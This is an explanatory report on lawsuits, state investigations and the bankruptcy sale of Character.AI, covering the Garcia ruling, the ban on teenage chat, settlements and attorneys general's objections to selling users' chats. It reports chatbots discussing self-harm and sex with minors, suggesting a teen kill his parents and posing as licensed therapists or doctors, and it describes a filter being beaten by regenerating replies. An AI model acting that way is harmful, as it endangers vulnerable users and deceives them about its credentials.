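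Conway left open whether the company's language models are speech, but some accounts went further. Courthouse News reported her as saying that they "are not speech", and a law firm titled its summary *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (Akin, 2025). MLex reported that Character.AI would now look for evidence on the question as the case moved towards summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial. Conway observed in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, but this did not affect the company's argument, which relied on the rights of its users.

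Supporters of the free speech defence criticised the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said it "misses the mark". The free speech group FIRE, on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called Conway's analysis "cursory" and noted that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The critics are persuasive about role-play, since the service offers characters, dialogue and plot. But unlike the dialogue in a traditional game, a language model's replies aren't written or approved by anyone before a user reads them, and the defendants needed to explain why this difference didn't matter.

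In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman also pointed out that if the company was not claiming to be the publisher, its own role under the First Amendment was unclear. The company had a reason to be vague, because calling the replies its own speech would have supported the families' claim that it was responsible for them. The same problem may explain why Conway's opening summary of the defences does not mention Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's content.

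### Whether the app was a product

All the defendants also argued that product liability law did not apply to Character.AI. Conway let the product liability claims continue. She reasoned that Sewell may ultimately have been harmed by his conversations, but that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). This reasoning works well for the lack of an age check, since a check would have kept a child out whatever the characters wrote. It is less convincing for a character's human mannerisms, because they consist of words.

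John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted by JURIST, objects to any strict liability for AI. He argues that courts can't foresee its full consequences and that it could discourage systems that do more good than harm. His argument is about what the law should be, and it would not protect a careless company.

Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, Law360 reported in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

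### Google and the founders

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. It said that it was an investor and a service provider, and that Garcia had not shown that the app contained any proprietary Google component. Conway agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and at that stage Conway had to assume this was true.

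Google also argued that aiding and abetting could not be combined with strict liability, because aiding and abetting depends on what a company knew and strict liability does not. Conway saw no conflict, because Garcia could still try to prove that Google knew the product was defective. Google's research into the dangers of its own models made that plausible enough for the claim to continue. The research would have been weak evidence at trial, since Google could have known about faults in LaMDA without knowing that Character.AI's model had them.

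Google's insistence that it and Character.AI were separate companies doesn't answer the component claim, because suppliers are usually separate from the companies they supply. After the ruling, a spokesperson also told Law360 that Google had not created, designed or managed "any component part" of the app, which would have answered the claim if the evidence had supported it.

Shazeer and De Freitas moved to dismiss the claims against them for lack of jurisdiction. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction did not apply, which left only her "alter ego" theory, that the founders and the company should be treated as one. Her complaint never used the phrase, and the founders said they had not realised she was relying on that theory. Conway denied their motion without finally deciding whether they belonged in the case. She gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence, after which the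 founders could file the motion again.

### Statements and safety changes

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, the month of the Texas suit, to make sensitive or sexual replies less likely. In March 2025 it added weekly emails telling parents how long their child had spent on the service and with which characters. JURIST quoted the company as saying its safety features were "designed especially with teens in mind". The emails didn't include what the characters had written, and parents received them only if the teenager chose to send them. They would have done little to help parents like J.F.'s or Juliana's, who didn't know that their child had an account.

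Character.AI's public statements were usually brief and conciliatory. After Conway's ruling, the company told reporters that it cared deeply about users' safety and wanted to provide an "engaging and safe" space. After the Senate hearing, it offered the parents its "deepest sympathies" but disputed parts of what they had said.

In her written answers, A.F. called the company's filter "a measure designed to look like intervention". She wrote that when it blocked a reply, a child could keep pressing return until the character produced one that got through. Her description matches the Texas families' tests and D.W.'s account of her son's chats. ParentsTogether's test conversations, the closest thing to an outside check, suggest that the protections often failed, even allowing for the group's broad definition of harm.

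A.F. pointed out that developers already detect requests that might infringe copyright, and argued that they could treat conversations about self-harm with the same care. She wanted them to alert rescue services and, if accounts were linked, parents. She also recognised that abruptly ending a conversation could make someone in crisis feel worse, which is a problem for any rule that only requires the chatbot to stop.

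On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, led by chief executive Karandeep Anand, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It would limit their daily chat time until the ban took full effect by 25 November. According to Fortune (2025), the company said that it wanted to set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety" and that it was going further than its peers. Teenagers could still use the service to "discover, play, and create". Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the company also acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should interact with the technology.

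The announcement came six weeks after the Senate hearing and the three September suits. It gave the families much of what they had wanted, since they had proposed an adults-only service as one safer design. At trial, they probably could not have used the change to prove earlier fault. US evidence rules generally exclude later safety measures for that purpose, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but allow such evidence to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

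The ban can work only if the company can tell who is a minor, which can be hard. By the company's own account, J.F. used a false name and a disguised email. Removing access also has risks for a child who depends on the service. Nina attempted suicide after her mother blocked it. The company withdrew access gradually, which gave families some time to prepare.

### The settlement

Duffy reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, both founders and Google. By the next day, the parties in all four states had asked their courts to pause the cases, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026). The reports give no amounts and do not say how the defendants would divide the cost.

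Nearly a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on young people's safety. The statement praised the company for "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens" and said the families would continue campaigning. Thirteen months earlier, the same lawyers had asked a court to shut the service down. The ban on teenage chat could explain some of the lawyers' change in position, but opposing parties often negotiate such statements as part of a settlement, so the praise is weak evidence that the company's measures worked.

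No report shows that the defendants have paid the families. The Colorado agreements were still awaiting approval in July 2026, when they were last reported on. In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

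The early bankruptcy papers don't show what the families are owed. In one, Character.AI cited "potential litigation related liabilities" as one cause of its cash shortage, according to *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small website that read some of the filings. Bot Mutiny found nothing in them about how the company would treat the lawsuits, and the company had not yet filed its list of debts. If Character.AI still owed the families money when it filed for bankruptcy, they would generally have to claim it alongside other unsecured creditors and might recover only part. Google and the founders are not part of the bankruptcy case, so the case would not by itself cancel anything they had agreed to pay.

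## What Texas and other states investigated

The settlements covered the families' claims and did not bind the states. A state can enforce its consumer and privacy laws without proving that the app injured a particular child, and a company can't force the state into arbitration under terms the state never accepted. Texas announced an investigation of Character.AI three days after the two Texas families sued, and another eight months later, but there is no report of a Texas suit over either. Kentucky and Pennsylvania sued. After the company filed for bankruptcy, most of the country's attorneys general tried to limit what it could sell.

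### The Texas investigation of December 2024

On 12 December 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced investigations into whether Character.AI and fourteen other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, had complied with two Texas laws. In *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies*, Smalley described Character.AI as the company "behind a chatbot that suggested a teen kill his parents". Paxton's announcement didn't mention J.F. or the lawsuit.

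The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act bars digital services from sharing, disclosing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission, and requires them to give parents tools to control the privacy settings on a child's account. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) sets notice and consent rules for companies that collect and use minors' personal data. The Texas Attorney General's Office said both laws extend to "how minors interact with AI products". Character.AI could have disputed that the SCOPE Act covered it, because the Act applies to services where users can socialise with each other. Character.AI's users could publish characters for other people to find, but they mostly talked to a language model.

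Texas treats a breach of the SCOPE Act as a deceptive trade practice, and the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each violation. Under the TDPSA, the maximum is $7,500 per violation, and the state must first give the company 30 days to correct the problem. The total could be large for a service with many young users, depending on how a court counted violations.

One part of the SCOPE Act addressed the kind of harm the families alleged, by requiring services to keep minors away from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Industry groups challenged the act as a restriction on speech, and on 30 August 2024, two days before the act took effect, a federal judge in Austin blocked the state from enforcing that requirement. In February 2025 he blocked other parts of the act, including limits on advertising to minors. Both rulings were preliminary, and they left in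 place the rules on data sharing and parental tools that Paxton cited.

The remaining rules therefore covered data and parental controls. A company could have followed all of them while its characters kept bringing up self-harm with teenagers. Both laws took effect in the second half of 2024, after J.F.'s mother had found his chats, so they also came too late for him. B.R. was still using the service then, but only until that October.

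### Characters presented as therapists

In August 2025 Paxton announced an inquiry into Character.AI and Meta that was closer to the families' case. JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025) described the central question as whether the companies' chatbots had misled children into believing they were receiving legitimate mental health support. The theory, based on Texas consumer protection law, was that a company may be deceiving its customers if it offers the public a character called "psychologist" or "therapist", because the name may imply professional credentials that the character doesn't have.

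The inquiry also covered privacy. Paxton said in a statement from the Texas Attorney General's Office that children were often getting generic replies "engineered to align with harvested personal data and disguised as therapeutic advice". He sent the companies civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over information before any lawsuit. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the demands required details of how the companies collected data, trained their models and protected minors.

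The Texas families had made a similar claim, but the state had an easier task because it would have needed to prove that the presentation was deceptive, not that the advice had made any child ill.

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on a narrower version of this theory. It alleged that the company was violating the state's Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence to pose as a licensed medical professional. The state announced the suit on 5 May 2026 and asked its Commonwealth Court to stop the conduct immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reported that the case concerned a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

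Responding to Pennsylvania, Character.AI said its user-created characters "are fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". It told News From The States that every chat carried a prominent disclaimer that the character was not a real person, and that it added warnings not to rely on characters for professional advice. The response applies equally to the Texas inquiry.

The reply is convincing for a user who knowingly writes a scene set in a therapist's office. It is weaker if a character insists that it holds a real licence, because the user must decide whether to believe the character or the disclaimer. The American Psychological Association has warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a chatbot tells them. The phrase "user-created" also omits the company's role, since its model generated the characters' messages.

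### What became of the Texas inquiries

Texas has not publicly reported suing Character.AI, settling with it, or closing either inquiry. The December 2024 inquiry was still open in August 2025, when Paxton's office called it an existing investigation.

Paxton pursued other companies in the meantime. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in May that he had sued Discord, another of the fifteen companies from December 2024, accusing it of exposing children to predators. On 23 October he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked for an order blocking minors from ChatGPT and requiring a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) listed Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox, but not Character.AI, as companies he had sued or settled with under consumer protection law over the previous year.

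Paxton was running for the US Senate, and the newspaper described a "flurry" of such lawsuits during his campaign. Character.AI was a small company that had already barred minors from open-ended chat, so it may have been a less attractive target than OpenAI. By October Character.AI was bankrupt, which made large penalties hard to collect. These are only possible reasons, since Texas has given none.

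### Kentucky sues

Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the day after Garcia's settlement became public. His suit was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). His office's *Complaint*, filed in Franklin Circuit Court, names Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and the company as defendants, but not Google.

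Coleman repeated many of the families' allegations about the characters' human-like design, the weak age limits and filters, and sexual conversations with children. He cited the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old, whose ages match those of Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta.

Coleman made different legal claims, relying on several state laws, including Kentucky's general consumer protection statute and its new Consumer Data Protection Act. He alleged that the company had told parents the service was safe and suitable for minors, and had failed to disclose that its characters could claim to be real when talking to children. A court could decide whether those statements were misleading without deciding why any child died.

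The data protection claim looks less useful. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* noted that the act had taken effect only eight days before Coleman sued. New laws don't ordinarily apply to earlier conduct, and Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors in November. The act could still cover data the company kept, but most of the events in the complaint happened long before it took effect.

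Coleman asked for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged conduct. LegalReader reported that the penalties sought were at least $2,000 per violation. Character.AI said it was "reviewing the allegations". It pointed to its investment in safety features and said it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for US minors. This was a reasonable argument against an injunction, but it did not address the claims about what the company had told parents before the ban.

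In Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), two lawyers at O'Melveny, a firm with a practice in state investigations, called Kentucky's complaint a template for other states. They were advising companies to reassess their risks, so they had some reason to emphasise the threat. But most states have consumer protection laws that could support a similar case, and Pennsylvania announced its suit on the day the article appeared.

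No ruling on Coleman's claims has been reported. The bankruptcy didn't necessarily stop the case, because the automatic pause on lawsuits exempts states enforcing their own laws. The exemption doesn't cover collecting a money judgment, so Kentucky would have to seek any penalties alongside other creditors.

### The states in the bankruptcy court

Other states had been investigating with less publicity. The Illinois Attorney General's Office disclosed in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that Illinois and several other states began investigating after the 2024 Florida suit. They identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general also wrote to Character.AI and other AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

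Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and two days later 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. They wanted any sale to include protections for children and for users' private conversations, and they reserved the right to oppose a sale. They noted that the company had restricted minors' use voluntarily, so a new owner could reverse the restrictions.

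The company held conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The attorneys general said the conversations included sexual exchanges with children and discussions of suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the service had 12 million monthly users worldwide. Many of the US accounts must therefore have been inactive, and their owners might never have heard about the sale.

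Character.AI's promises about this data were inconsistent. The company told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). But the policy also allowed a transfer of personal data if somebody bought the company. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July while already looking for a buyer. The office also quoted a Character.AI chatbot telling a user that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission".

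Under bankruptcy law, a company can sell personal data if the sale is consistent with its privacy policy. If it isn't, a privacy ombudsman must review the sale, and the judge can approve it only if nobody has shown that it would violate other laws. The US Trustee and the states both asked for an ombudsman. On 18 November, Nguyen announced for Oregon in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) that the court would appoint one. According to North Carolina's account in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the ombudsman must report to the court before the company sells any assets.

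### The November objections

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for its app and user data. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the company offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on some liabilities, and would receive $350,000 if Character.AI sold to another buyer. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal its investment strategy.

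The attorneys general objected that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly chats that users wrote as minors or that contained sensitive data. They also argued that the company could not transfer the platform without the safeguards that state laws on companion chatbots require. Under the proposed contract, the buyer would not have to keep the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The attorneys general asked the judge to reject the bidder and its fee, or at least to exclude children's conversations from the sale.

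The states gained some transparency but did not stop the auction. On 24 November the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, on the condition that Character.AI name its backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Reports give different numbers of states because the coalition changed between filings. The 40 attorneys general in October represented 39 states and the District of Columbia. The 42 who opposed the sale of the chats in November represented 41 states and the District, all named in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Florida, Maryland and Missouri had joined by then, Massachusetts was no longer listed, and Texas was on neither list.

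Oregon gave a higher figure, "at least 42 states" and the District of Columbia, for a separate objection to a licence that Disney wanted to buy, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). Another state may have joined that objection, or Oregon may have counted the District twice.

### The auction and the sale hearing

Character.AI announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That was about two and a half times the opening offer. Disney won certain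 legal claims the company owned and a non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property for a separate $20 million. By comparison, Google's 2024 deal was worth about $2.7 billion.

The company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs would run the service, and that users' information would move with the platform so they could keep their accounts and chat histories. It also said it would not transfer any under-18 user's account or data.

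This was a substantial concession, since the states had asked the company, at a minimum, to exclude children's conversations. But the exclusion works only when the company knows a user's age, and B.R., for one, had probably registered as someone older. The age checks the company introduced with its 2025 ban may have caught some such accounts, though probably fewer of the abandoned ones. The exclusion also appears not to cover chats by people who have since turned 18, a group the states had specifically mentioned. The company did not explain what would happen to the children's data it kept.

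Neither sale is final. The court planned to consider them on 3 and 4 December, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), but later moved the hearing to 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves them, the company expects to complete both around 31 December. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase. The company said in October that it would shut the service down if it found no suitable buyer.

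Character.AI wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, so the bankrupt company, not the new owner, would have to pay any penalties owed to Kentucky. Smirks and Pangs has said it will maintain the current safety and privacy standards, but that commitment is voluntary, as is the ban on teenage chat. The judge could make such commitments binding by including them in the order approving the sale. Otherwise the states would have to rely on their general laws, and perhaps sue the new owner if it let children back in.
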